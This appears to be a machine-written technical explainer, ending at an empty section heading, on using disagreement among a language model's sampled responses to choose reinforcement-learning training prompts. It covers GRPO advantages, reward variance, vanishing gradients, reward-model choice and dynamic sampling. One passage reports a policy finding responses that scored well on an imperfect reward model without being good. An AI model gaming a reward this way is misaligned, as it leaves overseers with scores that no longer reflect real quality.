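# Choosing training data by how much a model's own samples disagree

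## What does it mean for a model's samples to disagree?

A large language model produces text by sampling. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different responses, which may earn different scores. When researchers use these differences to choose training data, they favour prompts on which the model's samples differ and make little or no use of prompts on which the samples are all alike.

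The practice has four main uses. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts, developers use disagreement among those attempts to find prompts that can still change the model. In preference tuning, they draw several responses to one prompt, pair a better one with a worse one, and train the model to favour the better. In steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output). They can compute this vector from the contrast between samples that behaved differently on the same prompt. In active learning, where people can label only part of the data, developers use disagreement among samples to help choose which questions people should label.

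### One question, eight rollouts

Suppose a developer is training a model on the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", whose answer is 24. The model being trained is called the policy, here meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The developer samples eight complete responses from the policy, called rollouts, which form a group of size G = 8. A verifier, a program or model that scores rollouts, gives each one a 1 if its final answer is 24 and a 0 otherwise. If the final answers are 24, 24, 24, 12, 12, 18, 22 and 36, three rollouts score 1 and five score 0.

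Training on scores like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for refining language models. Developers previously used a reward model, a network trained to score responses as people would. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

The pass rate, p, is the probability that the current policy's response to a prompt scores as correct. We can only estimate p by sampling responses. If three of eight responses are correct, the estimate is 0.375, but another eight responses from the same policy to the same prompt might well contain two successes or four.

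Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm, converts the scores into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than the baseline for its prompt. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each incorrect one gets −0.375 / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. The training step then raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the five incorrect ones, by amounts that depend on these advantages. A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer; if only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each incorrect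 rollout's would have been −0.38.

The standard deviation of 0.484 comes from dividing by G when computing the variance, as *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) does. Some software divides by G − 1 instead, which gives 0.518 and advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. The coding of the reward doesn't change the advantages. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for training reasoning models, scores answers +1 or −1, and three successes in eight still produce +1.29 and −0.77.

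Older algorithms train a separate network, called a critic, to predict the baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, argues that the group mean has an advantage besides needing less compute. Every rollout in the group is an attempt at the same question, so subtracting the mean cancels out the question's difficulty, which a critic would have to estimate and could get wrong.

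Now suppose that all eight rollouts end in 24. The mean reward is 1, every reward minus the mean is 0, and every rollout gets an advantage of zero. Eight wrong answers have the same effect. The formula actually gives zero divided by zero, but *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantage to zero. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) sets a small minimum for the standard deviation, and *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to it. The advantage is still zero in both cases because the numerator is zero, and it would also be zero without the division.

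A prompt whose sampled rollouts all received the same reward is a zero-variance prompt. (Dynamic sampling, which discards such prompts and draws others until the batch is full, is one response to them.) Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the probability that a group of G rollouts comes out unanimous:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.375 yields a unanimous group, all right or all wrong, about 2% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 does so 66% of the time. Larger groups are unanimous less often. At a pass rate of 0.2, the share is 41% with four rollouts, 17% with eight and 3% with sixteen. Unanimous groups are common in practice. Ellison and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on a pool of 17,398 maths problems, drawing prompts uniformly and sampling eight rollouts for each. Only 46% of groups from the 1.7-billion-parameter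 model and 53% from the 4-billion-parameter model contained both right and wrong answers. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37% and 43%.

### Reward variance and answer disagreement

Reward variance is the variance of the reward across rollouts for one prompt. When the reward is 0 or 1, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The eight rollouts above give an estimate of 0.375 × 0.625 ≈ 0.234. Such estimates are slightly low on average. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual correction, a factor of G / (G − 1), where G is the number of rollouts. This raises the estimate to 0.268. A prompt whose sampled rewards have zero variance may still have a pass rate between 0 and 1. At a pass rate of 0.05, for example, a group of eight rollouts will usually contain no successes.

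Disagreement depends on both the prompt and the policy, as Kim and colleagues stress. A question that splits one model's rollouts may be trivial for a stronger model, or for the same model later in training. Their work covers open-ended instructions, where no program can check the answer, so a second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 on a weighted list of criteria. The variance of these scores can't be calculated as p(1 − p), but it still measures disagreement, and identical scores still give zero advantage. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, seven scores of 80 and one of 81 produce almost exactly the same advantages as seven wrong answers and one right one.

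Answer disagreement is how much the final answers differ across rollouts. Measuring it does not require the right answer, which makes it available where no verifier exists. The simplest measure is the share of rollouts that give the most common answer. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns training models to express their uncertainty in words, criticises this measure as too coarse. Four rollouts ending in 24 and four in 12 have a top share of one half, and so do four ending in 24 and four ending in four other numbers, though the second set of answers is plainly more scattered. Entropy separates the two cases. If q_a is the share of rollouts that give answer a, the entropy in bits is

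H = −Σ q_a log₂ q_a

which comes to 1 bit for the even split and 2 bits for the scattered set. Semantic entropy applies the same idea after grouping answers that mean the same thing, so that "24" and "twenty-four" count once. Other measures compare answers through embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and *SAGE* warns that these can indicate low uncertainty even when all the final answers are incompatible. To an embedding, 22 and 24 may look nearly alike.

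The table sets reward variance beside entropy for several groups of eight, all on the question about 360.

| Final answers in the group | Share correct | Reward variance | Answer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 eight times | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 eight times | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight different wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 24 four times, 12 four times | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 24 four times, four different wrong answers | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
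| 24, 24, 24, 12, 12, 18, 22, 36 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 2.16 |
| 24 once, seven different wrong answers | 0.125 | 0.109 | 3 |

Eight rollouts that give eight different wrong answers disagree as much as a group of eight can, but their rewards have no variance, so GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. With a reliable verifier that checks only the final answer, reward variance does require some answer disagreement, because rollouts with the same answer receive the same score. Even when both measures are above zero, they can rank prompts in opposite orders. An even split between 24 and 12, with one of them correct, has more than twice the reward variance of one correct answer and seven different wrong ones, but only a third of the entropy.

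In *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled the model Qwen3-8B 32 times on a problem from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a given parabola. Two radii work, 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Nine samples kept only the smaller radius and answered 9. Four kept only the larger and answered 41. Six found one radius, allowed it to be negative as well, and added the pair to get 0. A verifier scores all nineteen 0, although they contain three distinct mistakes.

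Liu and colleagues sorted problems into four equal groups by how diverse the model's wrong answers were before training, and found that problems with more diverse errors were more likely to improve after RLVR. The pattern held even among problems the model had failed on every initial attempt, where reward variance was always zero and could not distinguish between them. This is a correlation, and problems with diverse errors may be closer to what the model can already do. Still, it suggests that answer disagreement carries some information about future learning that reward variance lacks.

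Answer disagreement has its own limitation, because a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. Some methods use no verifier and instead give a reward of 1 to each rollout whose answer matches the majority. *TRUER* (2026) works through a hypothetical group of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 make other mistakes. Under majority voting, GRPO would give the 18 wrong rollouts an advantage of about +0.88 and the 10 right ones about −1.13, so the update would reinforce the error. With a correct verifier, the right ones would have received about +1.48. The reward variance is higher with the mistaken rewards (0.246) than with the correct ones (0.215), so a filter based only on variance would not detect the error.

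Disagreement among samples can also be confused with the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over whole outputs or over next tokens. Developers often try to keep this entropy high so that the model keeps exploring. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that it can rise even when the model is only spreading probability among invalid outputs.

Developers can also turn diversity into reward variance on purpose. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* uses a weighted sum of an accuracy score and a diversity score as its reward. If every rollout in a group is equally accurate, differences in the diversity score can still make the rewards vary, so the advantages are not all zero and favour the more diverse rollouts. That may suit questions with several defensible answers better than questions with one correct answer, such as how many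 divisors a number has.

### Variance across seeds and variance of the gradient

Papers on training use the word "variance" for two further quantities, and neither describes how the rollouts for one prompt differ.

Results can also vary between training runs. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the outcome depends on chance. Rane and colleagues trained a small Llama model three times with GRPO and three times with a modified version. Final scores from their reward model averaged 0.488 for GRPO, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across seeds, and 0.457 for the modified version, with a standard deviation of 0.027. These standard deviations show how much the finished models differ, which helps in judging how repeatable a method is but not in choosing which prompts to train on.

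The other is the variance of a gradient estimate. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises expected reward fastest. A training step estimates it from one batch of rollouts, and another batch from the same policy would give a somewhat different estimate. Developers want this variance to be small, and a standard way to reduce it without changing the average direction of the update is to subtract a baseline from the rewards. They usually want more reward variance within a prompt, and having too little can increase the variance of the gradient estimate. *DAPO* observes that as a model masters more of its training prompts, fewer prompts in each batch contribute to the update, which can make the estimate noisier.

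### Before language models

Selection by disagreement is older than language models, and measures of both kinds have precedents. Answer disagreement resembles an idea from active learning. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training several models on the same labelled data, then asking for the label of an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. The members of this committee are drawn at random from all the models that fit the data so far. If the committee is large enough, the label of an evenly split input rules out about half of the remaining candidates, a gain of one bit of information. On two toy problems, one of which was guessing a hidden number from "higher" and "lower" replies, error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but only as an inverse power when inputs were chosen at random.

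The committee, however, consists of different models, while rollouts come from a single one. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) reserves "disagreement" for several models and calls the spread of one model's outputs "uncertainty". Committee members disagree when the data so far are consistent with more than one answer, whereas one model's rollouts may differ only because sampling is random.

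The use of reward variance comes more directly from work on robots and games. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots to reach many different positions, with a reward only on arrival. At first, most goals were so hard that the robot never earned a reward, and it soon had nothing left to learn from the easy ones. The researchers therefore concentrated on "goals of intermediate difficulty", which the current policy reached with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and trained a second network to propose new ones as the robot improved. Any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave much the same result.

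Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, replaced the band with a score. They worked with automatically generated mazes and navigation levels, where the leading methods tried to pick levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible. Regret can rarely be computed exactly, and they found that the usual approximations tracked the agent's success rate instead, so training kept returning to levels the agent had already mastered. They rank levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and credit this definition of "learnability" to Tzannetos and colleagues. They interpret p as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, and note that the product is the variance of a single pass-or-fail trial. Foster and colleagues later applied the same score to maths questions for language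 models.

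## Why does reward variance affect how much a model learns from a prompt?

In the simplest possible policy, the product p(1 − p), which Rutherford and colleagues used to rank mazes, is also the slope of the expected reward, or how fast the pass rate rises as training adjusts the policy. When a prompt's reward variance is small, this slope is close to zero, and the model learns slowly even if most of its answers are still wrong.

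### A policy with one adjustable number

Imagine a policy that can give only two responses to a prompt, one right and one wrong, and that has a single parameter, θ. Its pass rate is the logistic function of θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is simply p, and its derivative is the reward variance:

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

At θ = 0 the pass rate is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At θ = −4.6 both are about 0.01. Raising θ by 0.1 therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to the pass rate in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

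A training algorithm can't compute this derivative directly, because it has only sampled rollouts to work with, but it gets the same number on average. Each rollout contributes its advantage multiplied by the derivative of its own log-probability. If the baseline is p, a right rollout has an advantage of 1 − p and a derivative of 1 − p, so it contributes (1 − p)². For a wrong rollout both numbers are −p, and it contributes p². Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

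p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

When p is close to 0, nearly every rollout is wrong and contributes almost nothing, because failure was expected. A correct rollout contributes a lot but is rare. When p is close to 1, nearly every rollout is correct and contributes almost nothing, while the rare wrong one contributes a lot.

In a real network, with many parameters and many possible responses, the same calculation gives a gradient of p(1 − p) · Δ, where Δ is the average log-probability gradient of the right rollouts minus that of the wrong ones. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a study of an optimiser, splits GRPO's expected update in a similar way. Two prompts with the same reward variance can have very different values of Δ. If a faulty verifier scored rollouts by tossing a coin, the variance would be at its maximum, but Δ would be zero and there would be nothing to learn.

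*Prompt replay* (2026), building on Foster and colleagues, multiplies the reward variance by a measure of how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to its weights, and concludes that the best prompts have a pass rate of 50%. This product is only an upper limit on the squared size of the gradient. Reward variance is highest at a 50% pass rate, but the product may peak elsewhere if sensitivity differs between prompts.

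### What changes when GRPO divides by the standard deviation

In a large group, the standard deviation by which GRPO divides each advantage is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the average update to θ becomes

p(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Update without division, p(1 − p) | Update with division, √(p(1 − p)) | Enlarged by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
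| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 10 |

Without division by the standard deviation, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 moves θ only 4% as far as one with a pass rate of 0.5, compared with 20% when the division is included. The standard deviation is small when successes are rare, so dividing by it makes each success count for more. The normalised advantage of a right rollout is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, 3 at 0.1 and almost 10 at 0.01. The effect is symmetrical, so GRPO gives the same boost to a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time, where failures are rare.

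Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that this update performs gradient ascent on 2·arcsin(√p), the function of the pass rate p whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function is steep at both ends, so raising one prompt's pass rate from 0 to 1% adds ten times as much to it as raising another's from 50% to 51%. The result holds for any policy, not just the logistic one, but it is exact only in an idealised case, where the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true ones and the small constant that software adds to the standard deviation is negligible. As that constant grows, the objective becomes more like p itself.

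Other algorithms maximize other functions of the pass rate p. Plain policy gradient maximizes p, and training only on the correct samples maximizes something close to log p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would maximize roughly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the one-parameter policy the log-odds is θ, so every prompt would get the same average update whatever its pass rate. How strongly variance affects the size of an update therefore depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

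Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. A flexible enough policy maximises all of them by answering every question correctly, although the choice may affect how training gets there. This argument assumes that a policy can always succeed, which it can't when predicting the probability of a random outcome, the task studied in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Models trained on that task with standard GRPO became extremely overconfident, while models trained with GRPO without the division, or with two other algorithms, were well calibrated.

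The boost to rare successes is also much weaker in groups of ordinary size. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand et al., 2026) derives a correction for finite groups. For the one-parameter policy, the corrected expected update equals the average standard deviation of rewards within a group. With eight rollouts, this is 0.464 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.209 at 0.1 and 0.026 at 0.01, where most groups contain no success and so produce no update. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 therefore gets 5.6% of the update that a prompt at 0.5 gets, which is much closer to the 4% without division than to the 20% in the table.

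GRPO can still improve a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the algorithm as a contrast between samples that scored 1 and samples that scored 0. Under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges over repeated rounds to a value higher than that of the reference model, the fixed copy that training should stay close to.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that low variance also limits learning in full-sized models. Their theorem covers any model that picks each token through a softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. For a single prompt x, with rewards between −1 and 1,

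‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD(x)^(2/3)

where V(x) is the expected reward, L is the length of the output, and STD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses. The remaining term, γ, is the most that the network's raw scores can respond to a small change in its parameters. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the limit on the gradient falls by a factor of 100. The expected reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side. A model whose responses are all equally poor has as small a gradient as one whose responses are all excellent.

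The theorem concerns the exact gradient, averaged over every possible response. Razin and colleagues extend it to PPO, an older algorithm that uses a critic. The same limit applies there at the start of each iteration. They also point out that Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes a tiny share.

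GRPO, however, rescales each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing both sides of the inequality by STD(x) leaves STD(x)^(−1/3) on the right. This grows as the standard deviation shrinks, so the theorem puts no useful limit on a normalised update. When rewards are graded, GRPO can turn a very small spread into full-sized advantages, as with the seven scores of 80 and one of 81. But if rewards are 0 or 1, the expected update still shrinks towards zero as successes become rare.

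To see how often this matters, Razin and colleagues tested two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no reward variance and a low average reward. One was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, and all its continuations scored about equally badly.

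They then compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the figures were 0.46 and 0.16. On IMDB film reviews, where most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, both were 0.72.

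These correlations have another possible explanation. If a model almost never produces a good response, a gradient estimated from samples will be poor, and learning could fail for that reason alone. To separate the two causes, the researchers built tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained small networks on images of digits, images of objects and pairs of sentences, so that each network spread its probability over several labels for every example. Then they rewarded one label per example. For some examples, the network had not learned to give the rewarded label, so nearly every answer earned the same low reward.

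On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. It succeeded on the others, and supervised training quickly succeeded on both groups. This is good evidence that a small gradient slows learning even without noise.

For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that training time grows at least as fast as 1/STD² under reinforcement learning, but only as ln(1/STD) under supervised training. The difference is large for the one-parameter policy. If θ follows the exact slope of p in tiny steps, the pass rate takes 108 units of time to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and 1,013 units to rise from 0.001 to 0.5. For the same two increases, supervised training on the right answer takes 5.6 and 7.9 units, and GRPO with very large groups takes 20 and 63.

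A little supervised training was also the remedy that worked. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101. Nine variations that raised the learning rate, made sampling more random or added an entropy bonus all did worse. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537, and using 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the supervised steps preserved 96% of that reward. The models are very small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from a model trained on human feedback.

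### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it puts in the right order. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the distances between them. In a follow-up paper, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved three theorems about the consequences of this difference. All three assume that training uses exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and that it maximises the expected reward, with an optional penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

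The first applies to any softmax language model. It gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, and this minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

with the variance measured at the start of training. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the score that the reward model gives. It also depends on how sensitive the network is to its parameters during training, and in theory a large increase in that sensitivity could make up for low variance.

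The other two theorems are about a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. One shows that for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The proof constructs an accurate model that ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, and an inaccurate one that gives a single good response a score of 1 and everything else a score near 0, mostly in the wrong order. Training with the inaccurate model takes time roughly proportional to one over the initial probability of that good response, as long as the penalty is not too strong.

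The remaining theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to only one response, and the two responses are different but equally good. A policy that almost never produces the first response gets almost no reward variance from the first reward model, and it will learn faster from the second.

These proofs show that such reward models exist, but not how common they are. To investigate that, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback. They used scores from ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgements. They also trained five reward models on different data mixtures, in which the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100%.

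They also made a sixth reward model that was perfectly accurate but had low variance by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which left every ranking intact. They put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

The sixth model was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of only 0.111. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly, and their variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. During roughly the first full pass through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. But with longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall, as the policy found responses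 that scored well but weren't good.

The researchers repeated the experiment four times with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia. In three of the repeats, they also changed other parts of the set-up. The table gives correlations across the reward models early in training, after the policy had trained on half of the prompts. The last column uses the average of a reward model's variance and its accuracy as the predictor.

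| Set-up | Variance and the rise in the reward used for training | Variance and the rise in true reward | Variance plus accuracy, and the rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards put on a common scale in a different way | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

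Reward variance is a good predictor of how fast a policy raises the score it is trained on, but a much weaker predictor of whether its responses get better, especially outside the first row. Each correlation also rests on only a few reward models. In the main experiment, ranking the five ordinary reward models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. The case that variance matters independently of accuracy depends on the artificial sixth model and on the comparison with the true reward.

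In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance did not produce the largest rise in true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance (0.549) and produced the largest rise in its own score (0.474), but it was also the least accurate and produced the smallest rise in true reward (0.108). GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance and produced the largest rise in true reward (0.176). The best reward model also varied with the policy being trained. RM-Tulu-V2-8B worked best for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B worked best for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

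### A large gradient can also be a noisy one

So far the gradient has mostly been exact. In practice a developer estimates it from a few rollouts, and reward variance makes that estimate noisier. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculate the noise for a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With n rollouts and rewards of 1 and −1, the variance of one prompt's contribution is

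4σ² · p(1 − p) · (n − 1)/n²

where σ² is the variance, from rollout to rollout, in the length of the log-probability gradient. The formula assumes that rollouts are independent and that this length is uncorrelated with the reward. The noise is greatest at a pass rate of 0.5, exactly where the slope of the expected reward is steepest. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers should not give every prompt the same number of rollouts.

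A prompt with high reward variance is usually still the better one to train on, because the expected gradient grows faster with variance than the error in estimating it does. The expected gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, while the typical error is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). If two prompts are otherwise equal, one with a pass rate of 0.5 has a gradient about 25 times larger than one with a pass rate of 0.01, but an error only about 5 times larger, so its relative error is about five times smaller. Averaging over more rollouts reduces the error only as the square root of their number, so the harder prompt would need about 200 rollouts to match the relative error that the easier one gets from eight.

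Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, express this as a theorem about the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. For a pass rate below 1/4 or above 3/4, and at least three rollouts, they find that

SNR < 4N · p(1 − p)

where N is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and a pass rate of 0.01, the ratio is below 0.32, so the noise outweighs the signal. A notice on the preprint, dated September 2025, warns of an unspecified issue that may change its results. The inequality does hold in the one-parameter policy, where the ratio is N · p(1 − p)/(1 − 2p)² if the baseline is exact. Even if it holds in general, it is only an upper limit, and it doesn't cover pass rates between 1/4 and 3/4.

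Making the update bigger does not make it more reliable. *SocialRL* (2026) explains that dividing the gradient by a fixed standard deviation scales the signal and the noise equally, so their ratio stays the same. GRPO has to estimate that standard deviation from the same few rollouts, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, argues that this adds noise. Similarly, Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which increases their variance, did not change which reward models led to faster learning.

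A boosted update is least trustworthy when successes are rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that the part of the update that comes from successes then depends on very few samples, often just one. At a pass rate of 0.01, about 97% of the groups of eight with any success have exactly one. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65, whether it reached the answer by sound reasoning or a lucky guess.

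Even a large, reliably estimated gradient only shows how to raise the reward on that prompt. The pass rate could rise because the model has learned a method that works on other prompts or because it has memorised one answer, and the variance, p(1 − p), is the same in both cases. In the main reward-model experiments of Razin and colleagues, rewards on test prompts were nearly identical to those on training prompts, but the runs lasted only a few passes through the data. Their theorems show that low variance makes learning slow, but not that high variance makes it fast. A guarantee of progress, such as the Variance–Progress Theorem behind the MMR1 models, needs further assumptions.

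## What should be done with prompts whose samples all score the same?

GRPO gets no learning signal from a zero-variance prompt, but the developer has already spent compute generating its rollouts. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *No Prompt Left Behind* that generation took about half the time of each training step. A developer can leave these prompts in the batch, drop them, sample others to replace them, or change the algorithm so that the model learns from them.

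### How often a group is mixed

A group is mixed if it contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. The probability of this is one minus that of a unanimous group:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A developer who wants a mixed result from one particular prompt could keep sampling it, one rollout at a time, until it has produced both a success and a failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* works out how many rollouts this takes on average. With probability p the first rollout is right, and a wrong one then takes another 1/(1 − p) rollouts to appear. With probability 1 − p the first is wrong, and a right one takes another 1/p. The expected total is

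p(1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p)(1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

which is one divided by the reward variance, minus one. The last column of the table assumes instead that the developer samples the prompt in whole groups of eight and throws away each unanimous group.

| Pass rate | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Rollouts until one success and one failure | Rollouts per mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
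| 0.5 | 0.99 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.57 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 100 | 104 |

Unanimous groups often outnumber mixed ones. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* reports that the share of rollouts in unanimous groups rose from about 60% to over 80% as Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO. Le and colleagues found that unanimous groups made up between 30% and 99% of a batch, for opposite reasons in their two main experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model at first failed almost every problem in a hard dataset, so most early groups were all wrong. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on easier problems produced more and more all-correct groups as it improved.

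### What happens if they stay in the batch

Leaving zero-variance prompts in the batch makes the gradient estimate less precise, but it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction. If GRPO trains on fresh rollouts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its average update is (G − 1)/G times the exact gradient, where G is the number of rollouts per prompt. With eight rollouts, that is seven eighths of the gradient. This average already includes the unanimous groups, which contribute zero.

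Unanimous groups also make the update smaller. If 60% of the groups in a batch are unanimous and the software averages over all groups, the part of the update that comes from rewards is 40% as large as it would be if the software averaged over only the mixed groups. Adam largely cancels a constant reduction, but this one varies because the share of unanimous groups changes during training.

Other terms in the training objective don't shrink in the same way. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, or a bonus for keeping the policy's entropy high, and both also apply to unanimous groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested an extreme case with 190 maths problems that a small Qwen model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. Because there were no advantages to learn from, the penalty dominated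 the updates, and training mostly kept the model near its starting point.

Filtering removes this side effect but doesn't solve every problem with hard prompts. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) excluded zero-variance prompts from the penalty and the entropy bonus too. Training on hard problems became less unstable, but entropy could still grow out of control when a rare success occurred.

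### Dynamic sampling, step by step

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling to keep the number of useful prompts in each batch constant. In its main experiment, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 prompts and sample 16 rollouts for each from the current policy.
2. Score every rollout +1 or −1.
3. Discard each group with no right answers or 16 right answers, and put the remaining groups in a buffer.
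4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat, leaving the policy unchanged.
5. When the buffer is full, compute the advantages and make 16 gradient updates.

If 60% of groups are mixed, the first 512 prompts supply about 307 usable groups, so the system needs a second batch. It generates 16,384 rollouts in total to train on 8,192.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes dynamic sampling as drawing more responses to the same prompt until the results differ, and its formula calculates the sampling required on that basis. The procedure in *DAPO* drops the prompt and samples others, which usually takes far fewer rollouts. For example, if half the prompts in a dataset have a pass rate of 0.5 and half have a pass rate of 0.01, the *DAPO* procedure with groups of eight needs 15 rollouts on average for each mixed group, while resampling one of the hard prompts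 until it yields a mixed group needs 104. The procedure needs fewer because it mostly avoids the hard prompts, which supply only 7% of the groups it keeps. Plain GRPO has the same bias, since only mixed groups contribute to its reward signal.

### Gains per step and gains per rollout

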